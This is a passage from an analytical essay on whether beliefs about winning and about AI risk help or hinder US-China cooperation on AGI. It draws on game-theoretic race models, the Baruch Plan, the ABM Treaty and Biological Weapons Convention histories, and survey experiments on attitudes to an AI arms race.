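### When the race is a prisoner's dilemma

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, give two countries a choice between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. The model, which they built at RAND, works as follows:

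- Exactly one country develops AGI first. It gets A, and the other gets B.
- If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to x.
- If either accelerates, both pay a cost c, which covers loss of control, misuse and conflict between great powers.

Accelerating against a cautious rival raises a country's chance of being first by 0.5 − x, and being first is worth A − B more than being second. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if

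(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

If c is larger than the left side, the race is a trust dilemma, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. For example, if A is 10, B is 4 and x is 0.3, a country gains 1.2 by accelerating. Leaders who estimate the shared cost, c, at 1 are in a prisoner's dilemma, while leaders who estimate it at 2 are in a trust dilemma.

Only the difference between A and B affects the result. If leaders come to expect AGI to be worth 10 more to each country, the gain from accelerating stays at 1.2. If they expect only the winner to get the extra 10, the gain rises to 3.2. So in this model, believing that AI will create great wealth does a lot of harm to cooperation if leaders expect only the winner to get it, and no harm if they expect everyone to share it.

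Despite its title, the RAND report shows only the conditions under which the race would be a prisoner's dilemma. It doesn't estimate A, B, x or c, so it doesn't establish whether those conditions hold. It also assumes that both governments hold the same view of the benefits and risks, which rules out mutual optimism. Abraham and colleagues list differing perceptions among the extensions that could change the result.

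In this model, greater danger can turn the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma, but it can't make holding back the better choice for a country that expects its rival to accelerate. Either country's acceleration is enough to cause the full harm c, so holding back would prevent none of it, however large c is. This would change if a second accelerating country added to the danger. In the example above, holding back would be better even against an accelerating rival if the added danger were greater than 1.2.

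Another limit on fear is that dreading what happens when both sides race makes an agreement more valuable without reducing the temptation to break it. The payoff tables in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate this. In the race as its supporters see it, racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2 and restraint alone 0. After arguing that racing is more dangerous than supporters think, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the value of mutual racing to 1. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma, because racing alone is still worth 4, compared with 3 for mutual restraint. To reduce the temptation, a leader has to believe that racing is dangerous even when nobody else is doing it.

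### Beliefs about when AGI will arrive

In a second version of the RAND model, the countries choose a pace in every round, and AGI may arrive in any round. Until it does, they earn returns from the AI they already have.

If countries expect AGI to be far off, these interim returns matter more than the prize. Suppose accelerating has a net advantage of 0.2 when AGI arrives, while caution earns 0.05 more in each round before then. If each country has to choose one pace for good, caution is better only if AGI has less than a 20% chance of arriving in any given round, which means an average wait of more than five rounds.

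The assumption that a country does better by being cautious until AGI arrives may well be wrong. Companies earn a lot from better models long before they reach AGI, so a country that accelerated alone might do better in every round. In that case, expecting a long wait for AGI would make racing more attractive.

Long timelines help cooperation more reliably if the countries can react to each other. Each can threaten to accelerate permanently once the other does. If AGI is far enough away, this threat deters acceleration as long as each country does better per round under mutual caution than under mutual acceleration, even if it would do best by accelerating alone. But AGI ends the game, so a leader who expects it within months has little to fear from later retaliation, even if the other side detects the acceleration.

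### A leader and a laggard

Roussel and colleagues allow for one country to be ahead. In their model, each country either races, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses, with no risk. They describe four possible "worlds":

- In Preemption, both countries race.
- In Trust, each pauses if it expects the other to, and races if it doesn't.
- In Safe Harmony, both pause.
- In Subversion, the country that is ahead pauses and the one behind races.

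Which world the countries are in depends most on how bad losing control would be relative to the value of a safe win. The formulas in the paper's appendix give the following boundaries for two equally capable countries.

| Beliefs | Both race if the cost is below | Each pauses whatever the other does if the cost is above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, moderate uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
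| Winner's advantage of 0.7, low uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Between the two boundaries, the countries need to trust each other. Doubling the uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence makes a pause much easier to sustain, because neither side can be confident a sprint would succeed. Someone who doubts that superintelligence can be built therefore has less reason to race for it, even if they agree that it would be decisive and dangerous.

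A confident leader also behaves very differently here than in the worked example. In the winner-takes-all case with low uncertainty, suppose the leading country has an 88% chance of winning when both countries do the same thing. If losing control is twice as bad as a safe win is good, the leader prefers to pause even if its rival races. The trailing country races, because cutting corners is its best chance of overtaking a careful leader.

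The two results differ because the agreement in the worked example erases the leader's advantage. It resets the odds to 50%, which is a big loss for someone who expects to win. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a joint pause preserves the advantage, so racing adds a great deal of danger and only slightly improves the chance of winning. If the agreement in the worked example also preserved the lead, it would be worth 0.80 to a leader with an 80% chance of winning, compared with 0.53 for racing. Two overconfident rivals would then both sign, each believing that the deal preserved its own lead.

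Expecting to win is therefore an obstacle to agreements that let the other side catch up, but not to agreements that keep everyone where they are. The country that thinks it is behind is more likely to resist the second kind. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of when states deploy risky technologies, suggests that this problem is manageable if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable, because the laggard then holds back unless it catches up. There is less reason for confidence when the rivals are highly hostile.

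The 15% risk is a judgement based on surveys of experts. Roussel and colleagues note that median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5%, but that between 38% and 51% of more than 2,700 researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes about as bad as extinction. An earlier survey put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31%. These surveys cover the overall effects of advanced AI, so they don't measure how much more dangerous racing is than careful development. If racing carried a 5% risk, then under the formula for two equal countries with low uncertainty, both would race until the cost of losing control reached 2.9, up from 1.6. The model also treats a pause as risk-free, which makes pausing look better than it probably would be.

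### Knowing how far a rival has got

If mutual optimism comes from secrets, it seems that revealing them should help. In some models of technology races, it makes things worse.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race between several teams that each have a level of skill and choose how careful to be. Care slows a team down, so its score is its skill minus its care, and the highest score wins. The more careful the winner was, the less likely its AI is to cause a disaster. Each team also feels some enmity towards the others. With an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, and with an enmity of 0, it doesn't mind who succeeds. The table gives the chance of disaster with two teams, calculated from the paper's formulas.

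| Enmity | Range of skill, compared with the most a team can gain by dropping all precautions | Nobody knows anyone's skill | Each knows its own skill | Everyone knows everyone's skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Equal | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | Twice as large | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | Equal | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | Twice as large | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Armstrong and colleagues find that a race is safest when no team knows any team's skill, including its own, because a team then cannot tell whether cutting corners would win it the race. If each team knows only its own skill, the weak ones take most of the risks, and a weak team wins only when the others are weak too. If every team knows every team's skill, the leader cuts corners whenever the runner-up is close behind, which happens more often than all the teams being weak. But open information is safer than private information when enmity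 is low and skill doesn't matter much. They conclude that building trust, sharing technology and merging projects would reduce the danger by reducing enmity or the number of rivals.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to an earlier model in which the team with the highest score always wins. It also varies how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead improves the odds of winning. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety greatly improves those odds. States that learn they are far apart feel less pressure to cut safety, while states that learn they are close cut it drastically. The second effect is stronger only in highly decisive races, so in other races openness reduces the danger.

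Emery-Xu and colleagues find examples of both effects in the Cold War. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed American officials that the Soviet satellite programme was further along than they had thought. President Eisenhower, who had not been in a hurry, gave the American programme higher priority, and the first American satellite went up four months later. In this case, public information about a close rival sped up the race.

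Long-range missiles are cited as an example of harmful secrecy. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, so the United States built missiles quickly. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had 4 missiles to its own 40.

These cases illustrate the model but are a weak test of it, since Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to fit its categories. The missile case also shows that correcting a belief may not be enough. The United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, four years after it learned it was ahead. Something similar happened with the atomic bomb. Albert Einstein later said he "would have done nothing for the bomb" if he had known Germany would fail to build an atomic bomb. But the Manhattan Project kept taking risks even after it was clear that Germany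 would lose the war.

Leaders' beliefs about decisiveness can also change. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing their fission results. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more certain that a bomb would work, and the United States put far more money into building one. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress could make an AI race more dangerous in the same way. They cited the excitement about large language models as an example, relying on experts who thought human-level AI was decades away. Progress since then has been much faster than those experts expected. The warning still applies to the belief that a lead of a few months will be decisive, which can be wrong even if progress is fast.

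Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, view openness more favourably. Their model has two companies that watch each other and can change speed at any time, though they think the results might also apply to the United States and China. A company that can hide its progress until it releases a product can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so it has more reason to break an informal understanding to go slowly.

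In the earlier models, each side chooses only once, so information can only affect how recklessly they race. When the sides can respond to each other, information also helps them detect cheating. Knowing a rival's progress can therefore make an unrestrained race more dangerous and a slowdown easier to sustain. Governments that share information about their best AI systems would benefit from agreeing on some restraint at the same time.

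### When expecting transformation helps

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint also depends on the level of danger. Safety research steadily raises the level of capability that is safe, and a company that goes beyond this level exposes both companies to a disaster that would end their profits. If the danger is low, the companies always race. If it is moderate, racing and keeping pace with safety research are both stable outcomes. If it is high, keeping pace is still stable but racing is not.

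Restraint can be better for both companies even if the danger isn't enormous. Suppose that racing together would increase both companies' profits by 10% a year, and that safety research can keep up with 60% of full speed. Slowing to that speed would reduce their annual profit growth by four percentage points, so both would prefer to slow down if racing carried a yearly risk of disaster above about 4%. Even then, they might keep racing if the danger were only moderate, since each could expect the other to continue.

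A larger prize weakens the incentive to cooperate. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that once the market for AGI is large enough, companies race for it even though achieving it has a negative expected value. Tan, in *The Suicide Region*, asks why the United States and China are speeding up their investment while acknowledging that AGI could cause a global catastrophe. Standard investment theory predicts that great uncertainty makes investors wait. Tan argues that the two countries invest anyway because each is trying to pre-empt the other.

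States that believe AI will be transformative usually expect both more danger and a larger reward for getting it first. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that states would not sacrifice much safety to be first with a slightly better fighter jet, even against a bitter enemy. They would be more tempted to do so for a system that could change the balance of power, and such a system may also be harder to control.

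The worked example shows how these effects can offset each other. A leader expects to win with 80% probability, sees a 10% risk of catastrophe and puts the winner's advantage at 0.4. This leader signs, because the agreement is worth 0.80 and racing is worth 0.73. If advisers then convince the leader that the winner will take everything, racing is worth 0.62 and the agreement 0.50, so the leader refuses. To reverse that decision, the advisers would also have to raise the leader's estimate of the risk to more than about 17%. That threshold would be about 6% for a leader who expected to win with 60% probability, and about 21% for one who expected to win with 90% probability.

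Belief in transformative AI helps cooperation when it mainly makes leaders think that racing is dangerous, and hurts cooperation when it mainly makes them think that winning is valuable. If it makes them expect large benefits for every country regardless of who develops it first, it has little effect on the decision to race.

These conclusions depend on several assumptions:

- **The danger comes from racing.** In the worked example and in the model by Roussel and colleagues, stopping removes the risk completely. If other countries or companies would carry on, an agreement between two states would make them less safe than it appears to, and fear would be a weaker reason to sign.
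- **A catastrophe is equally likely whoever is ahead.** Some leaders think their own developers are careful and the rival's are reckless. For them, more danger is a reason to get there first.
- **Both sides mind a catastrophe equally.** When Emery-Xu and colleagues drop this assumption, the state that minds less takes more risks, and the more careful state responds by cutting its own safety.
- **There are only two sides.** In *Racing to the Precipice*, adding teams increases the danger when teams know everything about each other and when they know nothing. When each team knows only its own skill, adding teams can reduce the danger, because a weak team is then less likely to win.
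- **States pursue their long-term interests as if they were one person.** Roussel and colleagues note that an American president also has an election to think about every four years. A politician might reject a pause that would benefit the country, or accept one that is popular for reasons unrelated to AI.

The assumption about who causes the danger is the most doubtful one for the United States and China. Amodei's growing fear of AI made him want talks with Beijing, but it also gave him another reason not to fall behind, because he thought Chinese projects might be reckless.

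## What past arms negotiations show

The models in the previous section predict what leaders would do given their beliefs. Archives let historians compare what officials privately expected with what they agreed to. Three Cold War cases are useful here. The atomic energy talks of 1945 to 1949 test whether expecting a lasting lead blocks agreement. Missile defence, from 1967 to 1972, tests whether a change of mind can make agreement possible, and the renunciation of biological weapons tests whether low expectations prevent it.

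### How long the atomic monopoly would last

After Hiroshima, American officials urgently wanted to know when the Soviet Union would have its own bomb. The table lists some of their estimates. Most come from the historian Michael Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, and the 1944 estimate comes from Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

| Forecaster | Date | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Vannevar Bush and James Conant, science administrators | September 1944 | A lead of three or four years at most |
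| General Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project | September 1945 | Seven to ten years at a normal peacetime pace |
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | Perhaps six years |
| Groves | November 1945 | 15 to 20 years, if the Soviets worked in complete secrecy |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | Five years |
| CIA | September 1948 | Probably mid-1953, and mid-1950 at the earliest |

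The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. Groves made the largest error of anyone on the list, although he knew the most secrets. One was that an organisation he ran had bought up 97% of the world's known uranium. He also had a low opinion of Soviet engineers. Gordin points out that Groves was right about the obstacles, since ruined factories and a shortage of uranium slowed the Soviet project more than the physics did. But he didn't foresee how much Stalin would make the country sacrifice, and he seems to have ignored the Soviet spies in his own project.

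Groves's estimate nevertheless had the most influence. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how secrecy rules kept Bush, Conant and Szilard from making their case, while Groves could dismiss critics as uninformed. In early 1946, President Truman believed the American monopoly would last a long time, a belief the paper traces directly to Groves. According to War on the Rocks, Truman thought the Soviets would "never" match the American achievement.

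### Stimson's case for approaching Moscow

Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, had once hoped to trade atomic information for a freer political system in the Soviet Union. By September 1945, shortly before he retired, he had given up on this. In his *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, he proposed that the United States, with British support, make a direct offer to Moscow. The United States would stop improving and making bombs if Britain and the Soviet Union did the same, and would lock away its existing bombs if all three promised not to use one without the others' consent. Stimson wanted the three powers to settle this before involving the United Nations, because he thought the Soviets would not take a debate among many small countries seriously.

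Stimson wrote that whether the Soviets needed four years or twenty to build the bomb mattered much less than whether they would be "willing and cooperative partners" by then. He warned that negotiating with the bomb "rather ostentatiously on our hip" would only make them more suspicious and speed up their work. He admitted that his plan gambled on Soviet good faith and might give them the bomb a little sooner.

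Experts had told Stimson that the Soviets could build a bomb unaided in four to twenty years. His successor, Robert Patterson, used the same range in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman*. Patterson concluded that the American monopoly would end within twenty years, so the United States should try to prevent an arms race even though it would start ahead.

People who expected a long lead could still want an agreement if they cared about what would happen after the lead ended. Zaidi and Dafoe find that most American policymakers looked no more than about a decade ahead, so a twenty-year monopoly on the bomb was effectively permanent for their purposes. People who expected a short lead did not necessarily support sharing either. In polls from September 1945, about 70% of Americans opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, although 90% thought the country could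 not keep it for long.

How much officials valued the lead also mattered. James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, took a hard line until he found that the bomb was not helping him negotiate with the Soviets. He then adopted a version of Vannevar Bush's plan to share information and give up the bombs in stages.

### The Acheson-Lilienthal report and Baruch's changes

In March 1946, a State Department committee under Dean Acheson and a group of consultants under David Lilienthal produced the most detailed American plan. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer drafted much of it. The consultants thought inspectors alone could not stop countries from cheating, so they proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and run every plant that could contribute to a bomb. Countries could still run power stations, using fuel treated so it was unsuitable for weapons. The authority would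 spread its plants around the world, so that no country would end up with all of them if the scheme collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs and factories in stages and keep working on bombs until the authority existed.

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present a plan at the United Nations. Baruch kept the authority but made several changes:

- Violators would face swift punishment, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto it.
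- A survey of Soviet uranium and other resources would come first, before the United States gave up anything comparable.
- Private companies would keep much of the mining and refining.

In his speech of 14 June 1946, *The Baruch Plan*, Baruch said that before a country gave up "any winning weapons it must have more than words to reassure it". The United States would stop making bombs only once the system of control was working. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, objected that the Soviets had only two bargaining advantages: the Americans did not know how far they had progressed or what uranium they had. He said Baruch was asking them to disclose both before the United States decided whether to continue.

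Historians largely conclude that Baruch and his team didn't try harder for a deal because they expected the United States to dominate in atomic weapons for decades even without a deal. This is the best evidence in the case that confidence in a lead obstructed agreement. The United States still made an offer, but this confidence made the Americans less willing to improve it when the Soviets objected. The confidence was also badly informed. One war plan from January 1946 called for 196 atomic bombs, but the country had only about seven at the end of that year.

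However, distrust could have produced similar terms. According to an account from Los Alamos National Laboratory, Truman refused to give up American weapons without a guarantee that the Soviets could not build their own. A president who expected to lose the nuclear monopoly within three years might well have demanded the same guarantee.

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, responded with a proposal to ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would remain. The United States would have had to disarm almost at once, with little assurance that nobody else was building a bomb. At the end of December, the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining.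 The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

### Whether Stalin would have accepted any plan

In August 1945, before he had seen any American plan, Stalin started a crash programme to build a bomb. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) argues that he would not accept limits on Soviet sovereignty or anything that might lock in the American advantage, even briefly. This fits the models' prediction that the country behind is more likely to resist a deal that preserves the gap.

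He also opposed letting foreign inspectors into the country. Even Groves thought an agreement would need inspectors who could "nose into everyone's business throughout the world", as Time reported. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any scheme could have given Washington enough information without seeming to threaten the survival of the Soviet state. This is a severe form of the trade-off between transparency and security.

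Soviet cables show that in November 1946 Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. A scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation at the UN talks had warned that his country's position looked weak because it seemed to reject verification altogether. But the historian David Holloway, who describes the cables in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, doesn't take them as proof that Stalin wanted a deal. Stalin also had a propaganda motive, since a reasonable counter-proposal would make it harder for Washington to gain politically from its atomic monopoly. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

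Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the talks had more than enough reasons to fail, and that better-informed American policy would probably not have saved them. Even strong American supporters of international control gave up on it. By mid-1947, Oppenheimer no longer thought the Soviets would negotiate honestly, so he was asking the American delegate to withdraw from the talks.

In September 1949 American officials learned that a Soviet test had ended their atomic monopoly. If confidence in that monopoly had been the main obstacle to an agreement, their position should have softened. Instead, *The Baruch Plan* (Wu 1972), a study for Congress, reports that the talks stopped altogether that November, and the United States went on to develop the hydrogen bomb. The comparison is not clean, because by then the Cold War had hardened for many other reasons, including the blockade of Berlin. Still, losing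 a lead evidently doesn't make a government cooperative if it thinks it can gain another.

### McNamara's argument about missile defence

In the mid-1960s the Soviet Union was building interceptors around Moscow to shoot down incoming missiles, and the American Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted a system of their own. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, thought both countries were making a mistake, because if one side built a defence, the other would add missiles to be sure that enough got through. Both would end up paying for defences and for the missiles to overwhelm them, and neither would be safer.

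McNamara put this to Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, when Kosygin met President Johnson at Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967. Kosygin had told reporters in London that February that defensive systems saved lives and did not cause arms races. By McNamara's later account, Kosygin reacted angrily at Glassboro and said that defence was moral and attack immoral. He insisted on discussing offensive missiles as well, in which the United States was far ahead.

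Five years later, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in Moscow. It limited each country to two sites with 100 interceptors apiece, far too few to protect its population. In the preamble, the two governments agreed that limiting defences would help curb the race in offensive arms, as McNamara had argued.

Soviet leaders may really have changed their minds. American scientists had been making the same argument to Soviet colleagues since 1964 at the Pugwash conferences, a series of private meetings on nuclear dangers. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), gives these contacts some of the credit for the change in Soviet policy. But the Soviet Union had other reasons to sign:

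- **Its own system was disappointing.** The interceptors around Moscow would have struggled against decoys and multiple warheads, and the Soviets built only about half of the launchers they had planned.
- **It feared the American one.** In June 1968 the Senate refused to delay an American missile defence system called Sentinel. Three days later, Gromyko, by then foreign minister, announced that Moscow was ready to discuss limits.
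- **It had nearly caught up in missiles.** By about 1970 the Soviet Union had as many land-based long-range missiles as the United States, so a freeze would no longer lock in a Soviet disadvantage, as it would have in 1946.
- **Both sides could check compliance from space.** Satellites could see the large radars and launch sites that a national defence needed, so neither country had to admit inspectors.

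American leaders also had reasons to limit missile defence that were unrelated to McNamara's argument. It was expensive, and in August 1969 Nixon's version survived in the Senate only because the vice president broke a tie. Nixon's bargaining chip was therefore a programme that Congress might have cancelled anyway. Zaidi and Dafoe cite James Cameron's history of the system as an example of public opinion influencing arms control.

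Cost and near-parity explain why both governments wanted some limit. They explain less well why the limit was so low, since a government that still thought of defence as Kosygin had in 1967 would have wanted room to protect its cities eventually. The case therefore moderately supports the claim that a change of belief can help, but belief was not enough by itself. In a speech in September 1967, McNamara explained how missile defences fed the arms race, yet he also announced one, Sentinel, because Johnson was under pressure at home to build it.

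The ABM Treaty did less to slow the offensive race than its supporters hoped. In the foreword to Wu's study, written that August, Congressman Clement Zablocki saw hope that the end of the competition "may be in sight". But the accompanying agreement on offensive weapons limited launchers, not the number of warheads on each missile, and both countries went on adding warheads. Changes of belief helped both to produce the ABM Treaty and to end it. The United States withdrew in 2002, after President George W. Bush decided that missiles from smaller hostile states were a greater danger than Russia's reaction to an American defence.

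### Biological weapons and low expectations

On 25 November 1969, Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and destroy its stocks, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. A policy review that year had found little military use for them. Germs act slowly, depend on the weather and can spread to the side that uses them, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep the option, but Nixon saw no need for it. According to his speechwriter William Safire, he said the country would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons.

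Nixon also had political reasons. Protesters were attacking the American use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and in 1968 a nerve gas test in Utah had apparently killed thousands of sheep. Giving up weapons he didn't expect to use was an easy way to answer some of this criticism.

A treaty followed quickly. Britain had already proposed a ban on biological weapons alone, while the Soviet Union wanted one that also covered chemical weapons. Moscow dropped this demand in 1971, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. Low expectations of biological weapons made agreement easier for the United States, contrary to the claim that low expectations block it.

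Nixon's advisers thought biological weapons could do harm. Trials at sea in the 1960s had suggested that a cloud of germs could infect people over a very large area. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who advised the government, argued that these weapons could give poorer countries a cheap way to kill on a huge scale. The United States therefore had little to gain from owning them and much to lose if other countries acquired them. Someone who believes AI will matter little has no such fear of other countries' AI, and so has less reason to want a treaty.

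The same low expectations made the convention weak, since governments had little reason to accept intrusive inspections over weapons they didn't value. It has no inspectors. A country that suspects cheating can complain to the Security Council, but a permanent member can veto action against itself, the kind of veto Baruch had tried to prevent in 1946.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues had never believed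 the Americans had ended their own programme.

The two governments had signed the same treaty with very different views of the weapons and of each other. The United States could withstand this mistake because it still had its nuclear deterrent. If one government signed an AI agreement because it expected little from the technology, the agreement could fail in the same way, and the government that kept its word might lose much more.

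### Civilian uses, private developers and no finishing line

The ABM Treaty is the most encouraging of the three cases, but it limited missile defence, the technology least like AI. A large missile-tracking radar has little civilian value, so giving one up does little economic harm. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles. An agreement limited to large data centres might resemble the ABM Treaty more, because inspectors could at least locate the buildings, but those buildings also run the models that businesses use every day.

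The other two cases show how civilian uses can undermine an agreement. The Acheson-Lilienthal report depended on treating reactor fuel so that nobody could easily turn it into a bomb, but the treatment turned out not to work well enough. Negotiators later spent years trying to add inspections to the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would endanger the secrets of its drug companies and its defence research without catching cheats. AI companies would have similar objections, and far more of the economy depends on their products than depended on atomic energy in 1946.

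Governments controlled all three weapons programmes. Nixon could end the American germ weapons programme with an order, and the country's companies lost very little. AI companies have investors and customers, and can lobby against a limit or move work abroad. Zaidi and Dafoe expect the private sector to keep advancing AI whatever governments do. This may be too strong, since governments can regulate companies and restrict the supply of chips. Even so, a president's change of mind about AI would have less immediate effect than Nixon's did.

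The lack of an agreed finish line matters most for beliefs about winning. In 1949 American aircraft collected radioactive dust from the Soviet test, which showed within weeks that Groves had been wrong. Even so, forecasters had meant different things by "having the bomb", such as understanding the design, running a reactor, testing a weapon or building a stockpile. Gordin sees the same problem in forecasts of AGI, because nobody has agreed on what would count as AGI. Two governments could each believe for years that they were ahead, without any event that forced either to reconsider.

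Nuclear competition also had a natural stopping point. Once a country could be sure of retaliating after an attack, further weapons added much less to its security, which helped the United States and the Soviet Union accept near-parity by 1972. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop bringing a strategic advantage. If there is no such point, a government that had caught up with its rival would still have a reason to develop more capable AI.

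Officials negotiating in 1946 had also seen what an atomic bomb did to a city. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because they have no experience of it, and no AI accident has yet come close to Hiroshima. But some differences favour agreement today. Zaidi and Dafoe note that the great powers know far more about each other than the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1946, and that their economic systems are less opposed. The United States had no agents inside the Soviet Union then, whereas American and Chinese researchers now read each other's papers and can often test each other's models.

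## What surveys, experiments and simulation games show

Historians can find out how confident Truman was in the American atomic monopoly, but they can't observe what a less confident president would have done in 1946. Experiments come closer to testing a belief's effect, because researchers can vary the belief. Opinion polls show only what people already believe and want. If people who fear AI also favour a treaty, the fear may be the reason, or both views may come from something else, such as a general distrust of powerful companies.

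### An experiment with arms-race messages

The best-known experiment on this subject dates from June 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,000 American adults. They all read that analysts saw an "AI arms race" beginning, with the United States and China investing billions in AI for surveillance, weapons, cyber operations, propaganda and military command. Zhang and Dafoe then divided them at random into four groups of about 500:

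- **Control.** This group read nothing more.
- **Nationalism.** Some military and technology leaders wanted the government to invest much more in AI to stay ahead of China. According to a leaked memo by a senior security official, China's "21st Century Manhattan Project" had put it "on a path to getting there first".
- **War risks.** The two countries might rush to deploy military AI that they could not fully understand or control, and cause a catastrophe such as an automated escalation with nuclear weapons. Elon Musk warned that competition for AI superiority was the most likely cause of a third world war.
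- **Common humanity.** This group read the same warning about escalation, but with a quotation from Stephen Hawking instead of Musk. Hawking said AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation, but that with proper management it could serve "the good of the world".

Everyone then rated two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI so it doesn't fall behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that the country should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of a race, for example through common safety standards, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

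| Message | Invest more: agree | Invest more: disagree | Cooperate: agree | Cooperate: disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 49% | 14% | 49% | 16% |
| Nationalism | 48% | 17% | 46% | 19% |
| War risks | 46% | 20% | 50% | 16% |
| Common humanity | 50% | 13% | 51% | 15% |

Only the war-risks message clearly changed anyone's mind, and only about military investment. The Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a chapter of the same study, puts the fall in agreement at 27%. This is easy to misread as 27 percentage points, when the share who agreed fell by only three points and the share who disagreed rose by six. The figure seems to describe the average rating on a scale from −2 to +2. Among people who gave an opinion, that average fell from about 0.62 to 0.43, which is a large proportion of a small number. (This works out at about 30%, and the gap probably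 comes from how the researchers treated "don't know" answers.)

Support for cooperation barely changed. Given the size of the groups, the war-risks message could have done anything from lowering support by about four points to raising it by about eight. A large effect is therefore unlikely, but a modest one is still possible.

Even the result on investment is uncertain. The common-humanity group read the same warning about escalation, yet its support for military investment did not fall. Musk's mention of a world war may have mattered more than the warning itself, or the result may have been partly luck. Testing three messages on two statements makes six comparisons. If none of the messages worked and the comparisons were independent, there would still be about a one in four chance of at least one "significant" result.

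Many Americans also did not see the two policies as alternatives. Ratings of military investment and cooperation were almost uncorrelated (−0.05), so a campaign that makes people less keen on racing may do little to make them want a deal.

The experiment did not test either of the beliefs that people blame for the lack of coordination. No group read a message saying that America would probably win or that AI would change little. The nationalism message came closest, but it suggested that China might win, which is a reason for fear rather than confidence. The follow-up questions covered only policies, so we don't know whether readers came to expect a war or a Chinese victory.

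Two much smaller American experiments in 2026 tried to involve people more deeply. In the first, 39 participants considered whom they would trust with sole control of superintelligent AI, and most concluded that they would trust nobody. In the second, 40 participants played a US president deciding whether to attack China after an AI breakthrough. Neither exercise significantly changed attitudes to cooperation.

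These samples were too small to detect anything but a very large effect. If each experiment had two groups of about 20, it could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations, or roughly 0.9 to 1.4 points on a seven-point scale if answers varied by a typical amount. Participants already gave an average of 5.6 to 6.1 when asked whether a joint international project would be better than a race, so the exercises would have had to move almost everyone to the top of the scale to produce a detectable rise.

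In the second experiment, about 90% of conservatives ordered the attack, compared with 20% of liberals, although the two groups had similar views on cooperation. The sample was tiny, but the result suggests that people who like cooperation in general may not choose it in a crisis.

### Fear of AI and support for international rules

A much larger study suggests that fear makes people want safety without making them want international rules in particular. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Each person saw nine pairs of hypothetical plans for regulating AI and chose one plan from each pair. The plans varied at random in whether they promoted safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms wrote the rules, and whether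 the rules were national or international.

Respondents were about 12 percentage points more likely to choose a plan if it promoted safety instead of innovation. Making the plan international instead of national added only about three points. But in the two countries that matter most for an agreement, Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference.

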